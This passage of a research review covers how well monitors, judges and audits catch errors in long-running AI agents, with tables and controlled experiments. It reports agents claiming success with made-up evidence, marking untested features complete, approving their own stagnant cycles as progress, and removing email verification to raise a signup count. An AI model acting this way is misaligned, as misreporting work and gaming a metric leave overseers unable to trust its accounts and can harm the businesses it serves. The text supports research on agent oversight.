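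Rolling back to an earlier state has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it after the restore. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared state that a local restore does not reach. More than half of these failures would therefore violate the rollback model's assumption that attempts are independent.

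The coding agents spent many steps on repairs that could not work. Zhao, Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in:

| Behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
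| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected a fault but misdiagnosed it. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones, so a long series of repairs is a reason to question the diagnosis. Made-up evidence appeared in 26 per cent of failed runs, counting runs where it was not the main behaviour. It usually began at lock-in or later, when an auditor most needs a reliable account of the work.

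More frequent audits therefore help only if they use evidence independent of the agent's own account and lead to correcting the belief as well as the next action. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a shop opens on Sundays and keeps failing to book a visit. If it reviews its progress every five steps instead of every ten, it may notice the failed bookings sooner, but it will still plan for a Sunday. An audit that reopens the shop's website can correct the opening hours, and the agent can then discard the plans that relied on the wrong ones.

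Wang and colleagues estimated which controls would have reached the errors. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence would have reached them in 74 per cent of runs, the highest share of any control, and rechecking beliefs against the environment would have done so in 43 per cent. These figures are Claude's judgements about the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The study covers 96 of 203 available runs, chosen in batches instead of at random. In nearly all of them the agents changed nothing outside their own sandbox, so the study provides no evidence about errors that reach a customer or a bank account.

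### Whether finding the error improves results

Even a model assigned to watch for failures can miss most of them while a run is in progress. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 coding runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run was already past lock-in. Its positive answers were correct 82 per cent of the time, but it identified only 18 per cent of the lost runs. Giving it the main requirements of the task raised this to 29 per cent. The gain was especially large where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3 to 22 per cent.

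The monitor flagged fewer than 9 per cent of failures before lock-in. A perfect check every ten steps would find at least 29 per cent of the errors by then, so the monitor's weakness mattered more than the interval. However, the monitor was instructed to recognise lost runs, and one that looked for mistaken assumptions might do better early on.

Locating an error is harder than recognising a failed run. Rahman and colleagues gave six large models complete records of failed runs and asked them to find the first mistake. The best model named the exact step in 27 per cent of software runs and 32 per cent of computer-use runs. About half of the best models' answers were within three steps of the mistake, which may be close enough for rollback if the agent returns to a checkpoint a few steps before the suspected one.

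Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes, which it did better than the large models. To improve results, they had an agent attempt the same task several times, used Scout to score each complete attempt, and kept the highest-scoring one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this solved 90.2 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 78.0 and 75.6 per cent, but a single attempt by another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8 per cent.

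This shows that a good checker can choose among finished attempts. Scout never interrupted a run, and its score did not depend on where the mistake was, so the result does not show that finding an error during a run lets the agent repair it. The method requires about five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench. Some of the preprint's analyses are still placeholders.

### A cycle that begins with a measurement

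An agent that works in repeated cycles can audit itself at the start of each one. In the cycle that Park and Choi (2026) describe in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, the agent first reads why the previous cycle's work was rejected, if it was. It then measures the actual state before reading any saved summary, and then decides what to do. At the end of the cycle, a separate program checks outside records, such as a signup database. If nothing has improved, the program writes a rejection for the next cycle to read.

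The design followed a six-week deployment in which a web service ran an agent for 61 cycles. The agent judged its own progress and accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It recognised the stagnation but counted that finding as new analysis, and therefore as progress. After the owners made outside results the test of success, the agent moved from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This is one deployment without a comparison group, so other explanations are possible.

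Park and Choi then ran a small controlled experiment. An agent edited the signup page of an invented website, and a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up. The agent could not reach the simulator. After each of six cycles, one of three judges accepted the change or restored the previous version. Each arrangement had three repetitions, starting from about 33 signups:

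| Who judged the change | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Highest signups reached | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| A program that measured signups | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. The last row is zero because the program accepted a change only if signups rose. The stronger model's errors are better evidence. It accepted 40 per cent of the changes that did not help and rejected 38 per cent of those that did, because nothing in the files showed how the simulated visitors would react. In a second task, where the files showed the requirements, the same model accepted no useless changes. Independent measurement is therefore most valuable when the work itself does not show whether it succeeded.

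The experiment tested only the judgement at the end of the cycle, not the audit at the start. The sizes of the differences are uncertain because there were only three repetitions and the population of visitors was invented. The simulator counted only signups, so it rewarded the agent for removing email verification, a change that might harm a real company.

Park and Choi did not vary the inspection interval, but one of their runs shows why it could matter. Signups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104 in the first three cycles, then fell to 98, 97 and 91. A reviewer who measured signups after every cycle would have rejected the fourth change, while one who measured only at the end would have seen an increase from 33 to 91 and approved the result, including the changes that had made the page worse.

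### What developers do in practice

The best-documented routine comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with software projects too long for one context window, the limit on how much an agent can hold in context. The agent works in separate sessions and starts each one with no memory of the last. Anthropic compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge of the previous shift.

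The first session prepares records for the later ones. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference account of the method, these include a progress file, a Git repository and a list of features that marks which ones pass their tests. Each later session reads the records, then tests the basic functions before adding anything new. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes an agent building a copy of the claude.ai chat website. At the start of every session, the agent opened a chat, sent a message and confirmed that a reply arrived. This caught bugs left by earlier sessions before the agent built more features on them.

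The records alone would not be enough, because agents can record unfinished work as complete. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, describes agents that marked features as complete without testing them end to end, and later sessions that saw some progress and declared the whole project finished. Testing that a chat works provides an independent check on such a record, but it can miss errors in functions the test does not exercise, such as an export button.

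Neither Anthropic nor any other developer is known to have compared different intervals. In this routine, the interval between tests is one session, so its length depends largely on the size of the context window and not on a measured error rate. A model with a larger window could work longer between tests even if it made as many errors per step.

Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. In the typical failed coding run, a person checking at step ten would be three steps past the decisive error but about six steps short of its first visible sign, so they would have to test the agent's assumptions to find the error. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead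 of looking for evidence that could have exposed a particular mistake.
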